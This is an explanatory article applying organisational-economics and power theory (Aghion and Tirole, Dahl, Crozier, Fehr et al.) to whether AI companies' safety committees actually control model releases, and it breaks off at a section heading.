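# Whether formal changes in decision rights alter actual control over AI deployment and release

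## What is the difference between the right to decide and actual control?

Organisations and states often respond to a danger by changing who has the right to decide. A parliament might put the generals under a civilian minister, or a company might give a committee of its board the power to stop a product launch. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do this too. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee that can require the company to halt a release. Such a change settles who is entitled to decide, but it may not change who actually decides. Political scientists and economists have studied whether it does for most of a century.

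A hypothetical AI company has a safety committee of five directors, and its charter allows the committee to stop any launch. One Wednesday afternoon, the directors receive 200 pages of test results for a model that goes on sale the next morning. Customers have signed contracts, and journalists already have the announcement. One result looks bad, but by evening none of the directors can tell whether it reflects a real danger or a badly built test. They raise no objection, and the launch goes ahead just as it would have without a committee.

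Although nobody broke the charter, the committee had a *decision right* without *actual control*. A decision right is the recognised entitlement to make a given decision, and it can come from a law, a contract, a charter or company policy. Actual control is the ability to determine what happens when others want something else. Economists call these formal authority and real authority, after Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which traces the gap between them mainly to who has the information. One of the paper's footnotes describes a situation much like the Wednesday afternoon, in which company directors and outside thesis examiners usually have to rubber-stamp the decision if they get involved only when the documents arrive.

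### Approval, veto and advice

Rights over a launch differ in strength. The holder of an *approval right* must agree before the launch may go ahead. The holder of a *veto* may stop a launch that would otherwise go ahead. Someone with an *advisory role* gives an opinion before the decision but can neither make nor block it.

| | Holder agrees | Holder objects | Holder stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
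| Approval right | Launch goes ahead | No launch | No launch |
| Veto | Launch goes ahead | No launch | Launch goes ahead |
| Advisory role | Others decide | Others decide | Others decide |

An approval right and a veto differ in effect only when the holder makes no decision. A part-time committee often makes none, because the papers came late, the tests are unfinished, or the members cannot agree. The launch then goes ahead if the committee has only a veto, but waits if its approval is required. Because delay hurts the people who want to launch, an approval right gives them a reason to send the papers early and answer questions.

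The five directors had a veto, so the late delivery was their problem. If they had held an approval right, it would have been the company's problem, though they might still have signed with the contracts in front of them. A company can also reduce an approval right to a veto by adding a deadline after which silence counts as consent, so the name of a right is a poor guide until one has read what happens by default.

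### Which decision the right covers

"Launch" can refer to several decisions by an AI developer: whether to train a model, let its own staff and systems use it, offer it to outsiders as a hosted service, publish its weights, or withdraw it once it is out. *Deployment* means putting a model to use, inside or outside the developer. *Release* means making it available outside. A committee with a veto only over releases has no say over whether the company trains a model or lets its own engineers use it for months before release.

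Publishing the weights differs from the other decisions because anyone who has them, and enough computing hardware, can run the model without its developer. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that set how the model prioritises different parts of its input. In a hosted service, the weights stay on machines that the developer controls, and customers only send requests and receive answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples ranging from fully closed models to ones with downloadable weights. Google kept its model Flamingo entirely closed. Users can reach the image generator Midjourney v7 only through a particular application, while Anthropic's Claude 4 also takes requests from other companies' software, and OpenAI lets customers adjust GPT-5 for their own needs. Anyone can download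 Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

A developer that hosts its model keeps a good deal of control after release. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot unusual activity, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Without the developer's knowledge, the new holder can retrain the copy for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, build it into an agent that uses software tools, and pass the result on.

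The consequences of the five directors' mistake depend on what happened on Thursday. If the company began a hosted service, the committee can finish reading on Friday and, if its powers extend to withdrawal, have the model offline by Saturday. That would be expensive and embarrassing, but it would at least stop further use. If the company published the weights, the committee's right was useless after Wednesday evening. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible and emphasizes what developers do beforehand. It also reports that open-weight models are no longer the weak ones. When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk.

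After a developer publishes a model's weights, others still have some control over its use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies the platforms that distribute models, and the businesses that build on them, as the main remaining places to check who users are and monitor what they do. Developers can also mark weights so that investigators can trace a copy later, though a determined user can defeat the marking. A staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step, lets the developer reconsider as long as the early stages don't release the weights. There is also a case for giving up control deliberately. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues against publishing the most capable models, but counts independent auditing and less dependence on a few providers among the benefits of open weights.

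### How an outsider can tell who decides

Decision rights are easy to look up, but actual control has to be inferred, and the older literature on power helps with this. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance of realising one's own will even against the resistance of others. *Studying Power*, from Who Rules America?, sets this beside a later and more famous definition by the political scientist Robert Dahl. His 1957 paper *The Concept of Power* says that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By this definition, a policeman who diverts traffic has power over the drivers, but a man who stands on a street corner and orders them to keep to the right does not, because they would have done so anyway.

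Dahl made the idea into a subtraction. Let *w* be something A does and *x* the response of B. The amount of A's power is

$$M = P(x \mid w) - P(x \mid \text{not } w)$$

In one of his illustrations, the Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for the increase on television and 0.1 if he does not, so *M*, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.3. For a safety committee, *x* is the company holding back a launch and *w* is the committee's objection. Suppose the company holds back 90% of the launches to which the committee objects, but would have held back 85% of them anyway because its engineers had the same worries. *M* is then 0.05, so the committee has little control even though the company usually does what it wants.

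The second term is hard to measure because nobody observes what the company would have done without the objection. Dahl had the same problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the vote itself as a stand-in. A senator who only guessed the majority and voted with it, whom Dahl called the chameleon, would have ranked at the top. Likewise, the decisions of a committee that approves whatever it expects to go ahead will match the outcomes perfectly, even if the committee has no influence on them.

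Checking the order of events gives some protection against this. In another of Dahl's illustrations, the president of the XYZ Corporation announces each new policy and the top officials comply at once, but the head of sales had proposed every one of those policies to him beforehand. An outsider who wants to know who decides on launches should therefore check the dates on drafts, objections and launch plans before looking at the signature. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, a critic of Dahl, says the probability equations never proved useful, which seems fair if they are judged as a method of measurement. Dahl doubted that the necessary data would exist for most institutions. He kept the formula as a standard for finding flaws in the cruder measures people actually use, and it is still useful for that purpose.

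### Why a clean record proves little

A committee can also have control that leaves no trace, because people avoid moves they expect it to reverse. In *Constitutional Government and Politics*, Friedrich (1937) called this the rule of anticipated reactions. When asked how far public opinion influenced foreign policy, Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official of the British Foreign Office, could think of only one case in which the public had forced the office to change course, a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked most of the influence, because officials deliberated almost daily about how Parliament and the public would react and avoided moves that would have ended in a reversal.

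With a safety committee, *anticipated compliance* means that developers drop or change a plan because they expect the committee to refuse it. The committee then never has to refuse, and its minutes contain no evidence of its influence. A committee with a great deal of control can therefore have the same records as one with none.

If a committee reviews 20 launches and stops none, that record is weak evidence about whether it has control. If the committee has control and stops every launch that deserves stopping, and each launch independently has a 5% chance of deserving it, the probability of 20 launches without a stop is about 36%. If developers anticipate the committee and drop most of the bad plans themselves, so that only 1% of the launches it reviews deserve stopping, the probability rises to about 82%. If the committee has no control and never stops anything, the probability is 100%.

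| Hypothesis | Launches before the committee that deserve stopping | Probability of no stops in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no anticipation | 5% | 0.36 |
| Control, with anticipation | 1% | 0.82 |
| No control | Any share | 1 |

An observer who considered the three hypotheses equally likely at first would assign them 16%, 38% and 46% after seeing the record. The probability that the committee has either kind of control would fall from 67% to 54%, too small a change to count as a finding. A longer record would help only slowly. A run of launches without a stop would have to reach 59 to be less than 5% likely under control without anticipation, and 299 under control with anticipation.

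One refusal is much stronger evidence than any of this. If the committee stops a launch that the developers wanted, we can reject the hypothesis that it has no control, at least over launches of that kind. Friedrich similarly held that if an observer sees even one reversal, the influence of whoever caused it probably extends throughout the setting. But the developers must have wanted the launch. If the company was glad of an excuse to postpone an unfinished product, the refusal is not evidence that the committee has control.

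The 20 launches are also limited as evidence because they include only those that reached the committee. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued that researchers studying power had focused too much on decisions and overlooked "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decision-making to "safe" issues. Suppose the head of product decides which models count as new and which as minor updates, and only new models go to the committee. A risky model labelled a minor update would never appear in the committee's record. The committee would still have its right to decide, and its approvals might all be sound, but the head of product would control the launches that matter.

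Bachrach and Baratz also noticed that each side may anticipate the other's reaction. A President who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will see all of them become law, but this does not mean the President has power over Congress. Similarly, a committee that asks only for changes it expects the developers to accept can report that the company has followed all its recommendations, even if it has no power over the company. People also misjudge each other's reactions, so developers may drop a plan that the committee would not have objected to, or would never have dared to stop.

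Bachrach and Baratz distinguish holding the instruments of power from having power. A threat gives one side power over another only if the two want different things and the weaker side gives way because it fears a sanction it believes the other would use. They give the example of a famous general who may ignore the President's instructions if he judges that the President lacks the will or popular support to discipline him. Likewise, a veto gives its holder no power over others if everyone expects it to go unused.

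### When the rules change after the power has moved

Comparing a company before and after it rewrites its rules is not enough to show what effect the new rules had, because somebody chose them for a reason. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal, for whom the work is done, proposes at the outset whether she or the agent who does the work will hold formal authority, and picks whichever arrangement serves her better. Decision rights are thus partly a result of the same interests and bargaining positions that a researcher would like to use them to explain.

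Suppose a founder loses a dispute with the investors in March, the investors' allies decide on launches from April, and the board amends the charter in June to give those allies the right to do so. Anyone who compares the first half of the year with the second will attribute an earlier change to the amendment. It is just as easy to make the opposite error. A chief executive who is confident that a committee will never object can safely grant it a veto. When nothing changes afterwards, an observer may conclude that vetoes are useless, although this one simply went to people who were never going to use it. Theory of this sort gives good reason to expect that formal changes often follow shifts in power, but it does not measure how often.

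Open disagreement is better evidence because it partly shows what people would otherwise have done, which Dahl's measure of power requires. If the developers have said in writing that they want to launch in May, and the committee has said that they must not, what happens in May shows who prevailed. Domhoff quotes Dahl's 1958 complaint that two well-known theorists of ruling elites had never seriously examined a set of specific cases, and it is reasonable to expect such an examination for claims about boards and committees too. But open disputes are rare and atypical. They occur when one side has failed to anticipate the other's reaction, or when both think they can win, and a committee may prevail in one after quietly giving way a dozen times.

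Randomised reforms deal with the problem that people who already had power may have chosen the rules. For example, a government with 200 local offices could draw lots to decide which 100 managers may buy supplies without a superior's approval. Managers who were already powerful would fall into both groups in roughly equal numbers, so any later difference in what the groups buy, beyond what chance would produce, would come from the new right. An AI developer has only one board and one charter, so it can't run this kind of comparison. For a single company, the nearest substitute is a dispute in which both sides recorded what they wanted before either knew the outcome.

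## Why can the holder of a decision right fail to control the decision?

The five directors were free to object to the launch, and nobody had threatened them, but they let it go ahead because they could not judge one bad test result in an evening. Aghion and Tirole built a small mathematical model of this problem. In their model, the person with the right to decide would willingly use it if she knew enough, but she often accepts her subordinate's proposal because she doesn't. With a few assumptions about how much effort it takes to become informed, one can calculate how often this happens.

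### The model

In the model, a principal and her agent can carry out one project or none. The paper's examples include a board of directors and its managers, and a thesis adviser and a student. There are at least three projects, and at first they all look alike. Each party then puts effort into finding out what the projects would yield, and learns either everything or nothing. The principal learns everything with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*.

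| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *B* | The principal's gain from the project she likes best |
| *b* | The agent's gain from the project he likes best |
| α | The fraction of *B* that the principal can expect from the agent's favourite project |
| β | The fraction of *b* that the agent can expect from the principal's favourite project |
| *g*<sub>P</sub>(*E*), *g*<sub>A</sub>(*e*) | What it costs each of them to reach that probability of knowing |

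Both α and β lie between 0 and 1, and they measure how far the two parties want the same thing.

Suppose the principal holds the right to decide. If she has learned which project is best for her, she picks it, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent knows, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it. She expects α*B* from his proposal, which beats the zero she would get from doing nothing, and if she chose blindly she might hit on one of the projects that would do real damage. If neither knows, they do nothing. Their payoffs are therefore

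$$u_P = E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

$$u_A = E\,\beta b + (1-E)\,e\,b - g_A(e)$$

The middle term of each line covers the cases in which she has the formal authority and he has the real authority.

Each party chooses an effort while taking the other's as given. For the principal, a slightly higher *E* swaps some chance of getting *e*α*B* for the same chance of getting *B*, so she keeps going until the extra cost equals that difference. The agent's effort pays off only when the principal has learned nothing. Setting the derivative of each payoff to zero gives

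$$(1-\alpha e)B = g_P'(E) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-E)\,b = g_A'(e)$$

where *g*′ is the cost of a little more effort. The two efforts discourage each other. A principal with a diligent agent has less reason to investigate, and an agent whose boss is likely to overrule him has less reason to work out a proposal.

### An example with numbers

Let *B* = 1, *b* = 0.8 and α = 0.5, and let the costs be *g*<sub>A</sub> = *e*²/2 and *g*<sub>P</sub> = *E*². The conditions become *e* = 0.8(1 − *E*) and 2*E* = 1 − 0.5*e*, which give *E* = 0.375 and *e* = 0.5. The principal makes an informed choice in 37.5% of cases, and the agent's recommendation decides the outcome in (1 − 0.375) × 0.5 = 31%. In the remaining cases, nothing happens. The agent's choice therefore prevails in 45% of the decisions they take, although the principal could overrule him every time.

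Suppose the principal is an overseer with too few staff, which doubles the burden of learning, so that *g*<sub>P</sub> = 2*E*². Even if the agent did not react, she would cut *E* to about 0.19 and his share would rise to 68%. He also becomes more diligent because his proposals are more likely to go through, and this gives her even less reason to check. They settle at *E* = 0.167 and *e* = 0.667, and the agent's choice prevails in 77% of decisions. The decision rights are the same in both situations, so reading only the charter would not reveal the difference.

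The overseer might not notice much difference either. Her payoff after subtracting her effort falls only from 0.391 to 0.389, because she saves effort and receives more proposals. But if her role is to protect the public, the public does not benefit from the effort she saves. The value of what gets chosen, before subtracting her effort, drops from 0.53 to 0.44.

### Handing over the right

The principal can also give the agent the right to decide. He then picks his favourite project whenever he knows it, and she can only make a suggestion when he has learned nothing. The payoffs change to

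$$u_P^d = e\,\alpha B + (1-e)\,E B - g_P(E)$$

$$u_A^d = e\,b + (1-e)\,E\,\beta b - g_A(e)$$

and the effort conditions to (1 − *e*)*B* = *g*<sub>P</sub>′(*E*) and (1 − β*E*)*b* = *g*<sub>A</sub>′(*e*). She now investigates less, since he will ignore what she finds whenever he has an opinion of his own. He investigates more, since nobody can overrule him. The last row of the table uses the original cost *g*<sub>P</sub> = *E*² and sets β at 0.5.

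| Arrangement | *E* | *e* | Principal's choice | Agent's choice | No project | Agent's share of decisions taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal holds the right | 0.375 | 0.5 | 37.5% | 31% | 31% | 45% |
| Principal holds the right, oversight costs double | 0.167 | 0.667 | 17% | 56% | 28% | 77% |
| Agent holds the right | 0.125 | 0.75 | 3% | 75% | 22% | 96% |

In this example, making oversight twice as expensive shifts control more than half as far as giving the right away.

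The comparison depends on the numbers, but the reason for it is general. A right to decide makes a direct difference only when both parties know what the projects would yield and want different ones. If one party knows nothing, they follow the other, whoever holds the right. In the first row, both know in 0.375 × 0.5 = 19% of cases. If we read α and β as the chance that they prefer the same project, which the paper allows when only two projects are worth considering, they disagree in half of those cases. The right then directly determines the outcome in about 9% of all cases, or under 6% when oversight costs double. It otherwise affects outcomes only by changing how much effort people make.

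More oversight does not always discourage the agent. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ones in which both sides know beforehand which act is wrong, such as cheating on taxes or embezzlement. In those cases, closer checking makes people behave better. A committee that checks whether engineers ran the required tests is in a similar situation, but one that must judge whether a new kind of AI model is safe enough to sell is much closer to Aghion and Tirole's principal, who must find out for herself which choice is right.

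### When nobody knows

In the no-project column, nothing goes ahead because neither party is informed. Aghion and Tirole get this result by assuming that inaction has a known payoff of zero and that at least one project is bad enough to deter anyone from choosing without information. An AI developer with a launch date may have the opposite default. If it ships unless someone objects, and the efforts stay as they were in the first row, 31% of cases become launches that neither side understood. The principal still makes an informed choice in 37.5% of all cases, but those choices fall from 55% to 37.5% of the projects that go ahead.

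A decision holder's habit of accepting proposals makes sense only if the average proposal is better than nothing. Suppose a committee knows that one in 20 launches is dangerous but cannot tell which. If each sound launch is worth 1 and the dangerous one is worth −10, it does best to approve all 20, for a total of 9. If the dangerous one is worth −30, it does best to refuse all 20. The committee can only approve or refuse every launch, so it cannot block the dangerous one without also blocking the sound ones.

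One of the paper's footnotes describes how an uninformed principal can still use her decision right to get information from the agent. Suppose three projects are worth discussing and one of them would leave her with a loss. She cannot identify it, but she can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows her evidence that rules it out. She then accepts whichever of the other two he proposes. The footnote applies only to what economists call hard information, which the other side can verify at once. Demanding proof of safety does not help a committee if the developers can offer only their own judgement, or if the members cannot tell a good test from a bad one.

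### What the agent chooses to tell

So far the principal has had to investigate from scratch, but an agent often knows something at the outset that would make her work easier, such as which three of 50 test reports deserve reading. If he tells her, her probability of learning everything, *E*, rises, and his payoff changes by (β − *e*)*b* per unit increase in *E*. He gains the β*b* he expects from her informed choice but loses the *eb* he could expect from getting his way. He therefore tells her only if β is greater than *e*.

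In the first row of the example, with β at 0.5, the agent is indifferent between informing the overseer and keeping quiet. When oversight is twice as hard, *e* rises to 0.667 and he does better to keep quiet. So an agent who cares only about his own payoff tells the overseer nothing when she most needs help. If he holds the decision right himself, he can inform her without the risk that she'll use what he says to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole conclude that keeping authority at the top can stop communication when the two sides want very different things. If they want similar things and communicating takes some effort, giving the agent authority can stop it instead, because an agent who is sure to find the answer himself and can act on it won't bother to inform anyone.

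### What gives subordinates more control

Aghion and Tirole's abstract lists six things that give subordinates more real authority while formal authority stays at the top: overload, lenient rules, urgency, reputation, performance measurement and having several superiors.

An overloaded principal loses control in much the same way as the understaffed overseer. A principal with several agents has to divide her attention among them, and the burden on her depends on the total attention she gives. Under the assumptions of the first example, adding a second identical agent has exactly the same effect as making oversight twice as burdensome, so each agent's share rises to 77%. With five agents it reaches 92%. Aghion and Tirole also prove that the best size for an organisation always leaves the boss overloaded. If the agents' behaviour stayed the same, the last one hired would be a net loss, but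 the extra load leaves the boss too busy to interfere, which encourages all the agents to take initiative. She could in theory get this benefit by promising not to interfere, but nobody would believe her. So it may suit the people who set a safety team's budget if the team has more launches to review than it can read about.

Two cases in Aghion and Tirole's paper fit the phrase "lenient rules", although the body of the paper has no separate section on them. In the first, several superiors must agree unanimously before they can intervene. In the second, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent can start without prior approval, and the principal can stop the project only afterwards, at a cost. If withdrawing a product already on sale costs $5 million, a rational overseer will let any mistake worth less than that stand, even if she knows about it. This is another reason,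 besides who gains from silence, to prefer an approval right to a power of withdrawal.

Urgency has the most detailed treatment. The principal receives a proposal for a product that will sell until something better replaces it, *T* months from now. She can start selling on the agent's word or hold the product back while she investigates, but each month of waiting is a month of lost sales. To get a simple formula, suppose that she has the same chance *h* of learning the truth in each short stretch of time and that money next year is worth as much as money now. She should then investigate for at most *S* months, where

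$$T - S = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{h}$$

With α = 0.5 and an average of four months to learn the truth, the principal stops checking when four months of the product's life remain. If the product will last a year, she can investigate for eight months and has an 86% chance of finding out. If a competitor will overtake it in five months, she can investigate for one month and has a 22% chance. If it will last four months or less, she approves the proposal without looking at it. The paper's own version allows for discounting and for investigations that yield less as they go on, and in it she also tends to investigate less when the product's life is shorter. Aghion and Tirole add that an agent whose project the principal would dislike may gain by submitting it late, since she then has less time to overrule him. But a late proposal may also make her suspicious and lead her to examine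 it more closely. They do not fully analyze that game.

A principal may also choose not to overrule an agent. If she deals with many agents over time, she may want a reputation for intervening only when a lot is at stake, so that people keep bringing her ideas. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping because she knows she would prefer another project but still approves the agent's. In a single encounter she could not credibly promise such restraint, because she would gain by overruling him. The minutes would look the same whether she was showing restraint or rubber-stamping, so an outsider needs to know what she knew when she approved.

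Performance measurement gives the agent control through his pay. If the principal can measure profit, she can give him a bonus when the project turns out well for her. He then works harder to find a good project, and she checks less, partly because the bonus takes some of her gain. In the first example, a bonus of 0.2 that the agent values at face value raises his share of decisions from 45% to 64%. The paper cites General Electric in the 1980s, where the head office paid little attention to the old core businesses and managed them through budgets and bonuses. It was closely involved in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, whose results were harder to measure. If the bonus is large enough, the agent recommends what the principal wants, so losing control does her no harm. But the bonus aligns his recommendations only with the results it rewards. If a company pays its product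 managers for revenue, they may gain control over launches without becoming any more likely to recommend what a safety committee wants.

Having several superiors can weaken oversight even when they agree on everything. If five partners share the benefit equally, each receives only a fifth of the gain from investigating and hopes that another will do the reading. In the example, each partner then has only about a 6% chance of learning the answer. The chance that at least one of them learns it is 25%, compared with 37.5% for a single principal, and the agent's share rises to 64%. The result can reverse if the effort required is different. If each person can reach a 20% chance without effort but can't improve on it however hard they try, five people have a 67% chance that at least one learns the answer. Whether a committee knows more than one person therefore depends on whether each member can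 contribute something with little effort. When superiors disagree, any one of them may block the project, or the agent may play them off against each other and get his way.

Experimenters have since tested parts of this theory in laboratories and working organisations. The paper gives examples but no measurements, though it suggests signs of real authority, such as who gets courted within the organisation.

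### Know-how in a French factory

In Aghion and Tirole's model, knowledge is scarce because learning takes effort. People who benefit from the scarcity can also work to preserve it. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, the sociologist Crozier drew on his study of a French state manufacturer that he called the Industrial Monopoly. Its rules settled almost everything, including each person's tasks, and seniority determined who got which job, so supervisors could not reward good workers or punish bad ones. The director and his assistant had to decide every problem on the shop floor, although they could not know those problems at first hand.

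Machine breakdowns were the main problem that no rule could settle. The maintenance men knew how to repair the machines, while the production workers and their supervisors did not. A supervisor outranked the production workers and was responsible for output, but when a machine stopped he had to wait for a maintenance man he could not give orders to. Crozier found the lower supervisors remarkably detached. They rarely held strong opinions, their answers were often incoherent, and most took no pride even in the duties they could carry out without the maintenance men interfering. The few who fought back were the most dissatisfied and the only ones really involved in the factory's affairs.

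Crozier argued that in an organisation where nearly everything is predictable, people who control one of the few unpredictable things have power over everyone it affects, and that this power grows as such things become rarer. The usual response to a privileged group of experts, which is to write more rules and move more decisions to the top, can therefore strengthen the group. The rules take discretion away from everyone except the experts, whose work they still can't describe, and moving decisions up puts the official decision further from anyone who understands the problem.

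In the model's terms, the maintenance men kept *g*<sub>P</sub> high. Engineers who design a safety test, and who alone can tell whether a strange result is a fault in the test, could hold a similar position towards a committee, whether or not they want it. Crozier's evidence comes from two French organisations, and he warned that relying on French data limited his model. His claim about rarity is an interpretation of what he saw there, not a measurement. The case does show that a group without formal authority can gain a strong position over people who outrank it and keep that position as the rules around it grow stricter.

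### Orders need acceptance

A principal who knows what she wants may still not get it, because someone else has to carry out the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody refuses an order, because every decision leaves the principal and the agent at least as well off, on average, as doing nothing. They note that the agent's option to quit would matter if the principal's favourite project could hurt him badly. They also quote the economist Herbert Simon's (1951) definition of authority, in which a boss has authority over a worker if the worker lets the boss choose what he does. The worker will generally allow this only within a limited set of actions, his "area of acceptance".

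Chester Barnard, a telephone executive, had developed a similar idea in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). The Business Professor's *Acceptance Theory of Authority* explains that, in his view, authority flows from the bottom of an organisation to the top. An order is closer to a request, and gains authority once subordinates accept it. Barnard's "zone of indifference" covers orders that people follow without weighing them up, as part of what they are paid for. Nearly 20 years later, according to *Barnard's Regret*, he had come to think that moral responsibility and accountability might guide people's actions better than executive authority. The article builds on this by replacing indifference with ethical acceptance, so that what people are willing to do depends on both what they think is right and what they are paid.

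Employees' consent to orders can work for or against safety. Engineers may refuse to ship a model they consider dangerous, and Aghion and Tirole argue that contracts or the law should protect employees from orders they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal or polluting a river. The same engineers may resent a committee's order to halt a launch they have worked on for a year. Without openly defying the order, they can move the work to a project it does not mention, or take a long time to switch a system off. Crozier describes a lawful form of resistance in the French public services, the *grève du zèle*, in which staff paralyse the work by following every rule to the letter. This works because no set of rules covers everything, and managers depend on help they have no right to demand.

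How far people follow an order they dislike depends partly on what they expect to happen if they disobey. The political scientist Peter Feaver put this expectation at the centre of his account of military obedience. A manager who would need a year to replace her best engineers has little to threaten them with. A part-time committee may have even less if it can forbid a launch but cannot dismiss anyone, set pay or check whether the work has stopped.

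### Rights that a superior can take back

In the model, a principal who hands over a decision gives the agent an irrevocable right to make it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a subordinate inside an organisation cannot have such a right, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. In their view, formal authority exists only at the top, and everyone below has at most a promise that the boss will not interfere. No court will enforce that promise, and the boss keeps it only as long as she would lose more in future dealings by breaking it than she would gain today. Economists call this kind of promise a relational contract.

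A standard calculation shows when such a promise holds. Let *V* be what the boss gains in each period from having a subordinate who trusts her, *G* what she would gain by overturning today's decision, and δ the weight she gives to the next period compared with the present one. If one breach destroys the trust for good, she keeps her word when

$$G \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,V$$

Suppose a chief executive promises her head of safety the final decision on launches. The arrangement is worth $2 million a quarter to her because staff report problems early, and she values each quarter 0.9 times as much as the one before it (δ = 0.9). She will accept any refusal that costs her up to $18 million. If he refuses a launch worth $100 million, she will overrule him. If the company is running out of money and she values each quarter only half as much as the one before it, her limit falls to $2 million.

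A promise of this kind can hold through dozens of ordinary decisions and fail at the first one that matters a lot to the boss. The refusals she has respected are good evidence of how she will treat refusals of similar-sized launches, but little evidence of how she would treat a refusal to launch the flagship product. The head of safety can foresee this too, and may decide not to refuse the flagship.

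Baker and colleagues' claim fits well when a decision right comes from the person it restrains. It fits less well when that person can't change the basis of the right alone. Aghion and Tirole mention that shareholders have formal authority over mergers and changes to the corporate charter, and a chief executive can't cancel their vote because it has become inconvenient. In such cases, the argument applies to whoever can change the rule. If a safety committee gets its powers from a board resolution, a majority of the board can repeal the resolution or, if the rules allow it, keep the resolution and replace the committee's members.

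## What happens when organisations reassign decision rights?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal hands over a decision whenever it benefits from doing so. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested the model in *The Lure of Authority*, using a computer game played by paid volunteers. The players used their decision rights much as the model predicts, but most would not give one up even when keeping it cost them money.

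### A card game about authority

The experimenters recruited 504 people, mostly students in Zurich, for 17 sessions. In the main game, a principal and an agent saw 36 cards, one of which would determine their pay. The principal held the right to choose the card. At the start of each round, she could give that right to the agent, but she could not take it back until the next round. One card lay face up and paid each player 10 points. The other 35 lay face down. One red card was best for the principal, one blue card was best for the agent, and 33 cards paid nothing. Each player chose an effort from 0 to 100, which was the percentage chance of learning every card's value, and paid a cost that rose with the square of the effort. The player without the decision right then recommended a card, and the other player chose one.

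A player's favourite card was always worth 40 points to that player, and the experimenters varied how much it was worth to the other player. If the agent's favourite gave the principal 35 points, she lost little by letting him choose, and the model predicts that she would always do so. If it gave her 20, the model predicts that she never would.

| Principal's points from agent's favourite | Agent's points from principal's favourite | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation | Principal's average earnings, right kept | Principal's average earnings, right given away |
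|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

In the last two rows, principals earned 30% and 45% more when they gave the right away, but they usually kept it. Based on the effort that principals told the experimenters they expected from agents, giving the right away would have earned them more in 68% of observations in the third row and 92% in the fourth, so misjudging the agents does not explain their choice. Even after practice, in the second half of a 50-round version with a larger reward for delegating, principals gave the right away only 56.5% of the time.

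Fehr and colleagues think that people dislike being overruled. In their experiment, a principal who had given an agent the right to choose a card earned the same from the agent's favourite card whether or not she knew where her own favourite was. But principals who knew, and saw the agent choose a different card, were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had not known. The researchers suggest that these principals regretted giving up a choice they could have made well.

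The game also cleanly measures the effect of a decision right when software enforces it. Principals who had the right and knew the cards chose their own favourite every time, and agents in the same position did so 97% of the time. Principals who had the right but did not know the cards followed the agent's recommendation in 94% of cases. At the effort levels the model predicts for the last row, the agent's choice should prevail in 30% of the decisions taken if the principal keeps the right, and in 83% if she gives it away. The real shift was probably larger, because players with the right worked harder than the model predicts and players without it worked less. Between 30% and 50% of the players without it made no effort at all, although a little effort would have cost them almost nothing. If employees behave the same way, a safety team that loses its veto may also stop looking for problems.

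The volunteers earned about $35 for an hour. They could not send the cards late, ignore the other player's choice or quietly pick a different card afterwards. People in a working organisation can do the equivalent of all three.

### Purchasing officers in Punjab

Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The allocation of authority in organizations*, also ran an experiment that randomly assigned decision rights in a real bureaucracy. They worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 officers in 26 districts who buy everyday supplies for public offices. These officers normally need a monitor in the government's accounts office to approve the paperwork before a supplier gets paid. Some officers, chosen by lot, received more cash to spend without prior approval, and the monitor could ask them only for documents on a fixed list. Others could earn a bonus for getting good value, some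 had both changes, and the rest continued as before.

Giving the officers more authority lowered the prices they paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. The bonus alone had little effect. Greater authority saved the most money where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year, while the bonus worked only where he did not.

A supplier who expects to wait months for payment charges more, and an officer who can pay in cash avoids the extra charge. If the monitor is already prompt, the officer gains little by avoiding him. With a prompt monitor, the officer also has more influence over the final price, so a bonus gives him a reason to bargain.

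The same transfer of authority can help in one district and do harm in another. In a hypothetical example, a box of paper should cost 100 rupees. A careless officer adds 4 rupees if nobody checks him and 2 if somebody does, while a slow monitor adds another 15 through delay. Removing the slow monitor lowers the price from 117 to 104 rupees, a saving of 11%, but removing a prompt monitor raises it from 102 to 104.

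As the slow monitors show, when the holder of an approval right gains from delay or doesn't mind it, everyone who needs a signature has to wait. If a company's safety reviewers hold up harmless updates for months, engineers may start looking for ways to avoid the review.

The VoxDev article about the experiment, *Autonomy*, recommends combining greater freedom with rigorous audits after the purchase. It also warns that the long-run effects could differ, because greater autonomy might attract dishonest people to the job. An auditor who finds an overpriced box of paper can still discipline the officer, and the government has lost only a few rupees. An audit is much less useful after a decision to publish a model's weights.

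### Auditors in Gujarat

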